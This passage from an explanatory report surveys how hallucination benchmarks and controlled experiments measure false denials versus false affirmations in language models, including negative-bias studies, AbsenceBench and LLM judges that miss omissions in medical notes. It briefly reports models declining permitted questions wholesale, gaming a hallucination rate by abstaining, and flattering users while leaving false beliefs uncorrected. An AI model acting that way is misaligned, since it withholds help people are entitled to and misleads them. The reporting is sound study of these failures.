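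A later version of LLaVA, one of those three, errs in the other direction. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,000 questions from each set. On the hardest set, it denied 326 of the 1,500 objects that were present and affirmed 182 of the 1,500 that were absent. When the absent objects were chosen at random, it made 309 false denials and 43 false affirmations.

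Jayakumar and Thilak found that even the way a program reads the answers can reverse this pattern. Some programs compare the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" instead of reading the word it produces. LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has several entries for each word, which differ in capitalization and in whether a space comes before the word. A program that compares two entries the model never uses at that point counts 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers on the hardest set as "yes". The same answers then appear to contain 62 false denials and 842 false affirmations, and F1 falls from 82.2% to 76.1%.

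That difference is larger than the improvement that five of the six papers surveyed by Jayakumar and Thilak report on the hardest set. None of the six states how its program read the answers. Their results may still be right, but readers cannot tell whether the method was sound.

Opposite biases can also cancel out in the overall share of "yes" answers. *H-POPE* (2024), an extension of POPE, found that models leaned towards "yes" when asked whether an object was present, but in most cases towards "no" when asked about its attributes.

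Researchers still use POPE, but they do not all report enough to separate the two errors. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) measures performance by F1. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses accuracy and takes a higher figure to mean fewer hallucinations, although accuracy also rises when a model makes fewer false denials. *Beyond Logits* (2026) uses accuracy, F1, precision and recall. Precision is another name for positive predictive value and recall for sensitivity, and from these two a reader can work out both error rates when half the objects are present:

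- False-denial rate = 1 − recall
- False-affirmation rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For LLaVA-1.5 on the hardest set, with a recall of 78.3% and a precision of 86.6%, the formulas give 21.7% and 12.1%.

### "Refuted" and "not enough information"

Yes-or-no tests have no option for insufficient evidence. Fact-checking benchmarks such as FEVER and AVeriTeC separate claims that the evidence refutes from claims that lack enough evidence to judge. This applies the open-world assumption from the previous section, under which a claim with no support in the records is unproven rather than false.

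If a test has equal numbers of supported, refuted and undecided claims, a system that always answers "refuted" gets a third of the labels right. It would do better on claims that journalists have chosen to check, since many of those are false. FEVER's main score is stricter, because a system must also find the sentences that refute the claim. A system that always answers "refuted" without evidence would score zero, while one that always answers "not enough information" would still be right a third of the time. Few other scoring rules rank a correct but unsupported denial below an answer of "not enough information".

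A "refuted" label does not always mean that something is absent. A system that wrongly refutes "these two drugs do not interact" has made a false affirmation. To count false denials in a benchmark that uses this label, someone would first have to separate the positive claims from the negative ones.

### Long answers and what they leave out

Scoring a biography or a medical explanation is harder, since one answer can contain dozens of claims. FActScore, a method from 2023, splits a text into single claims and calculates the share that a reference source supports. False claims lower the score, but omissions do not. A text that correctly names four mild side effects of a drug and leaves out a fatal one would score 100%.

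Measures such as CHAIR, which gives the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are not in the picture, favour short answers. Li and colleagues found that InstructBLIP had the lowest CHAIR rate of the five models they tested, but its captions averaged only about eight words. When they asked LLaVA for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", its captions grew from 64 to 91 words and its rate of invented objects rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

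Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) try to correct for this in *HalluLens*, a group of tests for hallucination. In their LongWiki test, models write at least a paragraph on a subject from Wikipedia. The score, F1, combines precision, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, with recall, the number of supported claims measured against a target of 32. A model that makes one supported claim and no others has a precision of 100% but a recall of about 3%, which gives it an F1 of about 6%. The correction changed the ranking of the 13 models they tested. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, came second on precision but fifth on F1.

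This kind of recall counts the true claims in a text regardless of their importance. An article with 32 minor facts about a drug could reach the target without mentioning the drug's most dangerous interaction.

Explicit false denials are errors, but each counts no more than any other false claim. A text with 31 true statements and the false sentence "it has no known interactions" would have a precision of 97%. True denials may also lose points, because encyclopedias rarely list what did not happen and a program searching for supporting passages may find none. A model that always denied would still fail the test. If it were asked to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion and replied "there was no such cyclone", it would have no supported claims and score zero.

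### Questions about things that do not exist

Another HalluLens test uses questions about invented things, so a model is right either to deny that they exist or to abstain. Bang and colleagues made 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing parts of real names, and used language models to invent 1,950 more names of businesses, events and products. Models then answered requests such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica", and a second model judged whether each reply treated the thing as real. The false-acceptance rate is the share of replies that did, so it measures false affirmations.

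A system that always replies "there is no such thing" would have a perfect false-acceptance rate of 0%, as would one that always abstains. The best of the 13 models, Llama 3.1 405B, wrongly accepted 11% of the mixed names and 2% of the others. GPT-4o accepted 66% and 19%, and Mistral 7B accepted 95% and 78%. Google's Gemma models did well on the invented medicines because they declined to discuss any medicine, real or not.

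A low rate is therefore informative only alongside results for questions about real things. HalluLens provides these results in PreciseWikiQA, a test of 5,000 short questions answerable from Wikipedia. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | Invented things accepted | Real questions declined | Wrong when it did answer | Real questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 57 | 27 | 32 |
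| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 83 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 4 | 45 | 53 |
| Mistral Nemo | 83 | 1 | 76 | 24 |

The two Llama models rarely accepted an invented thing, but they also declined most questions about real things. GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo declined very few questions about real things but accepted far more invented ones. These models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show why a test needs questions about both real and invented things.

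A system that always denied would be wrong 100% of the time on PreciseWikiQA. All the questions are valid, so Bang and colleagues do not count an attempt to correct the question as declining to answer, and "No such person existed" would count as a wrong answer. That scoring is correct, but it puts false denials in the same total as wrong names and dates. For questions about invented things, correct denials are likewise counted together with abstentions. HalluLens would expose a system that denied everything, but it cannot show how often an ordinary model denies something real.

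To check that their invented things do not exist, Bang and colleagues searched a database or the web and found nothing. If the database has gaps, a model that correctly describes a real but obscure medicine would be counted as making a false affirmation.

Second, they define hallucination as a conflict with the model's training data or with the text it was given. In their example, a model trained up to September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, although Paris had since hosted the Games. They class this answer as outdated, not as a hallucination. For the same reason, they might not count a false denial of an event after a model's knowledge cutoff, even though it misleads the reader just as much.

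### Knowledge indexes

AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has a penalty for errors of the kind Kalai and colleagues recommend. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A second model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the index is:

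100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A model should therefore answer when its confidence is above 50%. The instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but not by how much, so the rubric is not quite open.

The penalty greatly affected the first results. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but when GPT-5 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time rather than abstaining, which puts its index at about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but made fewer errors, and came first with 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a system that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty, which would lower the confidence needed to make answering worthwhile to one third.

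Scores are now much higher. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from the version it launched in October 2026, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon still scored 54, the highest result listed in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. A system that always abstained would no longer rank near the top. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on the same questions.

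The separate hallucination rate is easier to game than the index. It is the share of wrong answers among all replies that are not correct, so a model can lower it by abstaining. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed the small model MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, 1%. Nearly all of its replies that were not correct must therefore have been abstentions or partly correct answers. A model that small probably abstained on most questions.

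A system that always answered "there is none" would score close to −100, the lowest possible result, because nearly every question asks for a particular name, date or number that exists. For the same reason, a model almost never gains by denying anything, and it loses nothing by assuming that every question has a sound premise. Outside the benchmark, however, people do ask about court cases and software functions that do not exist. A developer who relied on this index alone would have a reason to train a model to avoid true denials as well as false ones.

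It is also unclear how graders treat a denial. Their instructions reserve "not attempted" for replies that refuse, omit the answer, admit ignorance or ask for more context. "There was no such case" does not clearly do any of these, so it should count as incorrect. But the instructions include no example of a denial, so a grader could mistake a denial for an abstention, which would save the model a point.

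### How often benchmarks separate the two errors

The same two systems get very different results depending on the test. Neither knows anything.

| Test | Always denies | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | 50% accuracy, F1 of 0% | No rule for abstaining |
| FEVER, with equal numbers of each label | 0% without evidence | 33% |
| LongWiki | F1 of about 0% | Counts as declining every question |
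| HalluLens, invented things | 0% accepted, the best possible | 0% accepted, the best possible |
| PreciseWikiQA | 0% correct, all answers wrong | 0% correct, all questions declined |
| AA-Omniscience | Close to −100, the worst possible | 0 |

Few general benchmarks appear to report false denials and false affirmations separately. The closest thing to a count is a survey of ten benchmarks by Kalai and colleagues, although it was about abstention. Nine of the ten use a strict right-or-wrong score as their main measure and the tenth uses a rating out of 10, so none of the main scores can show whether a model denies too much or affirms too much. The ten are not a random sample, but they are among the tests that developers cite most often.

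Error penalties are becoming more prominent. Kalai and colleagues complained that hallucination tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards, but Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists AA-Omniscience as a component of the company's overall ranking. This gives developers more reason to teach models to abstain, but no particular reason to reduce false denials.

More specialised tests, which ask a model to find a particular kind of thing, can more easily count both false denials and false affirmations. They include AbsenceBench, which tests whether models notice missing text, and tests of whether models can find software flaws or drug interactions. But as with POPE, researchers who use these tests may publish only a combined score.

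General benchmarks could collect part of the missing information with little extra work. The graders for AA-Omniscience already sort every reply into four groups, and adding a fifth for denials would show how often models reject questions that have an answer. Measuring false affirmations would be harder, because benchmark designers would have to write convincing questions about things that do not exist and mix them with the real ones. If the two kinds were in separate tests, a model could learn to tell from the test alone whether its questions have answers.

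## Controlled experiments on saying no and on noticing omissions

Researchers can separate false denials from false affirmations by asking a model about the same fact twice, in wordings that reverse the right answer. Such experiments have not settled which error is more common. In some, models answer "No" or "False" too often, especially when they lack the knowledge to answer, while in others they accept false statements or fail to contradict them clearly. Related experiments test whether models notice that something is missing from a text, and most models are much worse at this than at noticing additions.

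### True and false versions of one statement

In *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2024) gave three models a passage and asked whether a statement about it was true. They used StrategyQA, a set of 2,290 yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. For each question they wrote a true statement, such as "The answer to the question is 'Yes'", and a false one with the opposite answer. Both statements depend on the same facts, so an unbiased model should misjudge them about equally often. The table leaves out replies that gave no verdict.

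| | True statements called false | False statements called true |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 27% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 18% |

One question was whether quartz could be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen. ChatGPT said the answer "Yes" was false and the answer "No" was also false, so one of its replies had to be wrong. The bias was weaker on BoolQ, an easier set of questions.

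Some errors in the middle column are false affirmations, as with "refuted" labels in fact-checking. A true statement may say that something is absent, and answering "False" then implies that it is present. The experiment measures a preference for the word "False", which is related to, but different from, a tendency to say that things are absent.

Song and colleagues also had the models rewrite the passage and the statement before judging the statement. ChatGPT then rejected fewer true statements (38%), but GPT-4 rejected more (45%). When GPT-4 extracted facts from the passage, it tended to return nothing, with replies such as "There is no information related to the question." It may then have applied the closed-world assumption, treating the information missing from its own extraction as a reason to answer "False".

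### The negative attention score

Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, found a similar bias when models check answers. They turned ordinary questions into ones like "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, 85% of Mistral 7B's "Yes" replies were right, but it said "Yes" to only 42% of the correct answers. Gemma 7B erred in the other direction on school mathematics. It said "Yes" to 84% of the correct answers, but only 55% of its "Yes" replies were right.

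To look for a cause, the researchers examined the models' attention. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Components called attention heads set how much weight each token gives to the tokens before it. The instructions in these tests contain the words "Yes" and "No", so researchers can measure how much weight each head gives to either word. The negative attention score of a head is:

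NAS = Σᵢ (*A*ᵢ,Yes + *A*ᵢ,No) × log(*A*ᵢ,No / *A*ᵢ,Yes)

Here *A*ᵢ,No is the attention weight from token *i* to "No", and the sum covers the tokens after the instructions. The first factor is large when a head attends strongly to the two answer words, and the second is positive when it attends more to "No" than to "Yes". A token with 3% of its attention on "No" and 1% on "Yes" adds 0.04 × log 3, or about 0.044. With the weights reversed it subtracts the same amount, and with equal weights it adds nothing.

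The score, summed over all heads, correlated with the models' confidence in "No" (coefficients between 0.36 and 0.63). The 100 highest-scoring heads overlapped by 74 to 80% across different kinds of question. This suggests that part of the bias comes from a fixed set of components, largely regardless of what the question is about.

Yu and colleagues then tried to correct those heads. They collected questions that a model could answer correctly in its own words and asked it to confirm the same answers. The right reply was always "Yes", so a "No" contradicted the model's own answer. They trained the model on the cases where it had replied "No", adjusting up to 30 heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. They undid any adjustment that raised the score. To avoid creating the opposite bias, they stopped if the total score fell below the lowest value they had seen on questions the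 model already confirmed correctly.

The table shows the results for Mistral 7B, before and after training.

| | Correct answers accepted | "Yes" replies that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 42% → 59% | 85% → 80% | 65% → 71% |
| School mathematics | 16% → 78% | 52% → 51% | 50% → 51% |

The model improved on MuSiQue, but on the mathematics questions it could hardly tell correct answers from wrong ones before or after the training. Removing a bias makes a model more accurate only if it has some ability to tell the cases apart. If about half of the proposed mathematics answers were correct, as the accuracy figures suggest, the share of wrong answers the model accepted rose from about 15% to about 75%. The training replaced many false denials with about as many false affirmations.

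### When the model lacks the knowledge

A later, more detailed experiment in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) tested whether models say "No" because they don't know the answer. It used four models from 2024 and seven datasets, including general-knowledge questions and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research.

They first sorted the questions by what each model knew. For datasets with short answers, they asked the question directly and let the model reply "Unanswerable". For yes-or-no datasets, they offered a statement, its negation and "I don't know", shuffled the order three times and kept only the questions the model answered consistently. This gave three groups for each model: questions it answered correctly, questions it answered wrongly and questions it knew too little to answer.

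They then asked each question in two formats. In one, the model had to answer "Yes" or "No". In the other, it chose between options A and B, which spelled out the two possible answers. For each format they calculated:

Δ = accuracy when the right answer is negative − accuracy when it is positive

The negative bias score is half the difference between the formats:

NBS = ½ × (Δ for yes-no − Δ for A/B)

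If the model always chooses one of the two answers, NBS is the increase in its share of negative answers when the format changes from A/B to yes-no, with positive and negative questions weighted equally. This is because accuracy on positive questions is one minus the share of them answered negatively, so Δ is twice the equally weighted share of negative answers, minus one. On MuSiQue questions that Llama 3.1 8B lacked the knowledge to answer, Δ was −0.204 for A/B and 0.819 for yes-no. The model answered negatively about 40% of the time with A/B and 91% with yes-no, for an NBS of 0.51.

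Applying this conversion to the paper's averages over all seven datasets gives the following shares of negative answers. An unbiased model would give 50%.

| | Knows the answer, A/B | Knows the answer, yes-no | Lacks knowledge, A/B | Lacks knowledge, yes-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 55% | 42% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56% | 67% | 63% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 43% | 57% | 53% |
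| GPT-4o | 45% | 50% | 42% | 64% |

GPT-4o showed no bias in the yes-no format when it knew the answer, but it answered "No" almost two-thirds of the time when it didn't. In the A/B format, it leaned towards the positive option when it lacked the answer. Llama and Qwen showed the same pattern more strongly. The paper reports a positive score in 85.7% of the 28 combinations of model and dataset where the model lacked knowledge, but its detailed results show 23 of the 28, or 82%. Four of the five exceptions are Mistral's.

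A model can have a positive score and still affirm too often. On PubMedQA questions that GPT-4o lacked the knowledge to answer, its share of negative answers rose from 23% in the A/B format to 39% in the yes-no format. That is a score of 0.15, but the model affirmed too often in both formats.

Song and colleagues tested three changes that might reduce the bias. The first was to give the models a passage containing the relevant facts. On questions where the models had lacked knowledge, this lowered Llama's score from 0.40 to 0.09 and GPT-4o's from 0.21 to 0.07.

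Letting the models abstain also helped, because "No" answers turned into abstentions more often than "Yes" answers did. Where GPT-4o lacked knowledge and the right answer was "Yes", 62% of its false denials became abstentions, compared with 34% of its correct affirmations. But some models also lost many correct denials. When the models knew that the answer was "No", the option to abstain removed 60% of Qwen's correct denials and 7% of GPT-4o's.

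Asking the models to reason step by step raised the score in most cases, and the researchers conclude that reasoning amplifies the bias. However, the score can also rise because the A/B answers become less negative. On questions where Qwen lacked knowledge, its share of negative answers fell from 63% to 49% in the A/B format but only from 92% to 90% in the yes-no format. Reasoning made GPT-4o and Mistral more likely to say "No" in the yes-no format, but Llama and Qwen slightly less likely.

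Reasoning can lead a model to a false denial. When GPT-4o was asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto, it correctly said "Yes". When it reasoned step by step, it identified the author as Matt Cohen, found "no widely available information" that he had studied there, and answered "No". Its failure to recall a record was only weak evidence that he hadn't attended.

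### The word "No" or the meaning

The two formats in that experiment offer the same choice, so the extra negative answers must come from the format. Song and colleagues also tried a third format with the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No", which let the model reply with a letter. Except with Mistral, this mostly led to fewer negative answers and better overall performance than asking for the word itself. They conclude that much of the bias is tied to producing the word "No".

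Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion, but the data support it less well. People tend to agree with survey statements whatever they believe, which psychologists call acquiescence. Braun tested five models for it on nine tasks involving legal texts. A neutral question offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, all five models chose the negative answer 31 to 203% more often when they had to say "Yes" or "No". There was no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

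Braun also reports that four of the five models answered "No" to the "disagree" question more often than they answered "Void" to the neutral question, and infers that models favour the word "No" whatever it means. But answering "No" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so these answers should be compared with "Valid" answers to the neutral question. All five models gave the "No" answer less often than they answered "Valid". GPT-4o, for example, answered "Void" to the neutral question 37% of the time. It rejected the statement that the clause was valid 63% of the time when this meant answering "No" to the simple question, and 57% of the time when it meant answering "Yes" to the "disagree" question. These results fit a tendency to reject statements better than a preference for the word "No", although the models may also have misread the double negative.

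Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, separated the two explanations by replacing "Yes" and "No" with neutral labels. They had five models play survey respondents and judge 210 statements about values, such as whether abortion should be legal. The models supported 74.5% of the statements when answering on a scale from 0 to 10, but only 60.7% when they had to answer "Yes" or "No". When the labels were 0 and 1, support was 65.7% if 1 meant support and 58.7% if 0 did. Most of the drop therefore occurred even without the word "No".

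The word had a clearer effect when the same models judged whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative.

| How the model answered | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| On a scale from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| With the letters K and L | 24.6% |
| "Yes" meant positive | 23.2% |
| "No" meant positive | 59.3% |

The models gave more negative judgments with the neutral letters than with the scale. Reversing the meaning of "No" changed the majority verdict, which shows that the models also favoured the word itself. These shifts are not false denials, because opinions and moods have no strictly correct answer, but they show that models can prefer both the word "No" and negative judgments.

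Models can also make false denials when they aren't limited to answering "Yes" or "No", as when ChatGPT stated that no interactions between Paxlovid and verapamil had been reported. If the bias toward saying no came only from the word "No" itself, yes-no tests would exaggerate how often models make false denials in their own sentences. The results of Lu and colleagues suggest that some of the bias would remain in those sentences.

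A preference for one short word could also produce a whole paragraph of mistaken explanation. Language models write from left to right, so a model that opens with "No" has to continue from there. ChatGPT's replies about quartz both began with "False" and then gave reasons for the verdict. Testing this would require comparing free-text answers to "Do these drugs interact?" with answers to "What happens if someone takes these drugs together?", which none of these experiments did.

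### Accepting false statements

In other experiments, models said "no" too rarely. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, collected 500 true statements and changed each one slightly to make it false. For example, they changed the country in "QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994" to the UK. They asked 15 models whether each statement was true, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable". The models were right about 85.7% of the true statements and 74.5% of the false ones.

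The gap between the rates of false affirmation and false denial may be larger than the gap between these figures. The researchers accepted both "No" and "Undeterminable" for false statements, but only "Yes" for true ones. The errors on true statements therefore include abstentions, so the rate of false denials was at most 14.3%. On false statements, an abstention counted as correct, so nearly all of the 25.5% of errors must have been false affirmations.

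The averages conceal large differences between models:

| | True statements judged correctly | False statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89.8% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.4% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 91.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.0% | 94.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.2% | 96.8% |

GPT-3.5 accepted about half of the false statements, while the two Claude models in the table did better on false statements than on true ones. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the journal version of the study, gives results for 24 models. Those released before GPT-4o in May 2024 averaged 84.8% accuracy on true statements and 71.5% on false ones. GPT-4o and later models averaged 91.1% and 91.5%. So it was mainly older models that tended to accept false statements, at least when asked directly whether a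 statement was true.

Models also made false denials on the same dataset. Suzgun and colleagues gave them prompts in which a user states a belief, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and then asks the model whether the user believes it. The right answer is always "Yes", whether or not the belief is true. Models got 92.1% of these questions right when the belief was true, but only 54.4% when it was false. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 22.0%. Some of the wrong answers were "Undeterminable", but others denied that the user held the belief, apparently because the model was judging whether the belief was true. When a false belief belonged to someone called James or Mary instead of the user, models got about 81% right. According to Nature Asia, newer models were still 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one.

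### Knowing that something is false without saying so

A model that can reject a false statement when asked to check it may not challenge it when the user asks for something else. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tests this with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers made 2,685 false statements from wrong answers to exam questions in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In one prompt, they asked whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers.

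When the user asked for search terms or papers, the models objected to the statement in 65.3% of their replies. Most models objected more often when the user asked them to check it, though the difference was small for the two Qwen 3.5 models. The models also objected less often when the user attributed the statement to a textbook rather than a friend.

Many of the objections were hard to recognise. Usually, fewer than half of the replies that objected said outright that the claim was wrong. Others used phrases like "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". Of all replies to these requests, 29.4% mixed an objection with praise or confirmation, and most of these put the praise or confirmation first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of mixed replies was 60.1%.

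A model can fail to object to a false statement without affirming it, for example by listing search terms without comment. If it writes that a paper "validates your finding", it has affirmed the statement. A reader may not see much difference, though, because both responses leave the false belief in place.

The researchers then asked 300 people to rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. English speakers rated the statements inaccurate 28.7% of the time after replies with only indirect objections, and 46.7% of the time after replies with an explicit refutation. Even an explicit refutation thus often failed to convince readers, perhaps because they missed it. The replies averaged about 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained objections. German speakers responded similarly, but among Chinese speakers, only replies that first affirmed the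 statement and then objected indirectly significantly corrected people's beliefs. The groups also differed in education, so language may not explain that result.

The models objected more often when they were made to begin their replies with "Wait a minute", and some objected as often as they did when asked to check a statement. In some cases they also objected to more true statements, so this intervention, like the training on mathematics questions, partly replaced one kind of error with the other.

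### Why the results differ

Differences in answer format explain some of the disagreement. Suzgun and colleagues used lettered options and let models answer "Undeterminable". Song and colleagues found that lettered options and the chance to abstain both reduced the number of "No" answers. The same model, tested on the same facts, should therefore give fewer false denials in a test with both features than in one that allows only "Yes" or "No".

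The model's knowledge probably matters too. The excess of "No" was largest on questions that a model lacked the knowledge to answer, many of which required combining several facts. The false statements in *Belief in the Machine* were small alterations of single facts. A model that has only partly learned a fact about QR codes and 1994 may accept the altered version because it resembles what it learned.

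The user's purpose can also change the answer. "Is this true?" calls for a judgment, while a request for reading material assumes the statement is true. *Pushback in a Haystack* provides the best evidence for this, because it tested the same models on the same statements with different requests.

A model can therefore deny too often and still fail to contradict users when it should. Suppose it doesn't know that two drugs interact. If a user asks "Do they interact?", it may answer "No". If another user writes "Since these drugs don't interact, what time should I take them?", it may suggest a time without correcting the user's false denial. Both users come away believing that the drugs don't interact. Making the model more willing to contradict users would help in the second case, but making it more likely to say "No" in general would make the first case worse.

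Models also differ too much for one conclusion to apply to all of them. Mistral was an exception to the pattern in one study, Gemma accepted too many answers in another, and several Claude models rejected false statements more reliably than they accepted true ones. The studies that found an excess of "No" mostly used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models no longer tended to accept false statements on direct questions, so the excess of "No" may have changed as well.

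### Finding missing lines

Models also have to judge absence when someone asks whether a document is complete. They are searching for omissions, so "nothing is missing" is an absence claim, and it is a false denial if something is missing.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, used 4,302 tasks to test whether models notice omissions. They deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes. The model received both the original and the shortened version and had to list exactly the missing lines. A simple program can do this perfectly by comparing the two texts. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 69.6%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes.

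For comparison, the researchers inserted lines from the Harry Potter books into poems and code and asked three models to find them. The models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. On average, they scored 56.9% lower when they had to find omissions instead.

The comparison is not quite fair. A sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a poem or a piece of code even to someone who has never seen the original, whereas a text with a missing line may still read well. Inserting another line by the same poet would have been a closer match. The F1 scores also do not show separately how often models overlooked a missing line and how often they listed one that was still there.

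Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deleted lines because of how attention works. Each token has a key, a set of numbers that determines how strongly later tokens attend to it. A deleted line leaves no tokens in the shortened text, so there is no key there to attend to. To test this, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line". The table gives F1 scores for three models without extended reasoning.

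| | Poems, no marks | Poems, with marks | Code, no marks | Code, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 87.4% | 35.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2% | 50.4% | 31.3% | 46.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 60.7% | 29.0% | 46.8% |

The marks raised the models' scores by an average of 41.9% when the number sequences were included. A row of underscores helped less, and the average gain for both kinds of mark was 35.7%.

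These results fit the explanation but do not prove it. The marks show where each gap is, which would make the task easier for a person too. The missing lines also have keys in the original text, which the model received. The difficulty may be comparing two long documents line by line. Even with the gaps marked, Claude scored only 64.9% on code, so finding the gaps was not its only problem.

Reasoning helped somewhat, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 63.6% to 71.2%. When reasoning, models often wrote several times as much text as the document contained, perhaps because they were reconstructing it. These scores come from models available in the first half of 2025, and today's much stronger models may well do better. But most deployed systems face a harder task because they have no complete original to compare with.

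### Omissions without an original

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to review answer keys, which are meant to list every acceptable answer to a question. The models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. The researchers claim this result only for the review set-up they tested.

In their explanation, which does not depend on attention, a reviewer can check a wrongly included answer because it is on the page. To notice a missing answer, the reviewer first has to think of it, which the author of the list failed to do. In the terms used earlier, a wrongly included answer is a witness to the mistake, but an omission leaves no witness in the list.

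Chen and colleagues also found that models are better at judging items than at listing them. They showed models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". Qwen2.5 models judged single words with F1 scores of 60 to 77%, depending on their size, but scored only 26 to 48% when they had to list all the words that fit the rule. Reasoning reduced this gap from 26 points to one for GPT-5.1. With a clear rule and a short list, a model can check each word in turn, but it cannot do this when nobody can list the candidates.

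AI "scribes" now write medical notes from recorded consultations, and developers use a second model, called a judge, to check them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge designs. They made pairs of notes that were identical except that one left out a fact from the consultation, or contained an added or altered one. Fox's company runs judges of this kind.

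A judge passes this test if it scores the flawed note lower than the correct one, so guessing would succeed half the time. The judges succeeded on 79 to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but only 50 to 63% of pairs with omissions. In practice a judge has only one note to score, which is harder still. The design that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, so a warning barely indicated whether anything was missing. The judges could not reason before answering. A judge from the Gemini family did somewhat better on single notes.

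Telling a judge to look for omissions as well as errors did not solve the problem. One judge given this instruction reported omissions more often but was not much better at distinguishing incomplete notes from complete ones. It flagged 40% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the complete notes.

Checking whether each fact was present, instead of searching for what was missing, did help. The judge first listed the facts in the consultation, then looked for each one in the note. One version used a separate check for each fact and flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. Another followed the same procedure in a single prompt, with reasoning allowed, and flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both were clear improvements, but even the second version failed to flag almost two-thirds of the notes with omissions.

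Human reviewers may not have the same imbalance. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and about the same share of the omissions. The task was different, so the comparison is rough. But if omissions were harder to find just because nothing in the text marks them, the physicians should have missed a larger share of them than of the other errors. They may have avoided this because they knew what such a message should contain and could check the draft against that.

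## How training treats yes and no

A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text. It then learns from example answers, a step called fine-tuning, and from reinforcement learning, in which a person or program scores its attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Any of these stages could make a model too ready to deny or affirm. Training can shift the balance, since Yu and colleagues' correction for negative bias made Mistral 7B accept many more answers, both right and wrong.

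However, there is no direct evidence of where negative bias comes from. Song and colleagues found that models say "No" most often when they lack knowledge, but they tested only the effects of different prompts and left the causes in training to later work. Research on incomplete databases, false documents and code reviewers shows how training could produce false denials or false affirmations, but not which cause affected the models Song and colleagues tested.

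### Records of what people found

Most databases record what people found and leave out what they looked for but didn't find. The computer scientist Hammoudeh notes that patient records list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but may omit those they have ruled out. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes the same problem with TCDB, a database of over 4,000 proteins that help carry signals across cell membranes. If asked for examples of proteins that don't do this, a biologist could only answer "all other proteins". But some of those proteins belong in TCDB, and nobody has added them yet.

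A developer training a model to recognise such proteins therefore has positive and unlabelled examples, but no confirmed negatives. The easiest solution is to treat every unlabelled example as negative. This is the closed-world assumption again, and it teaches the model to deny whatever the database's compilers missed.

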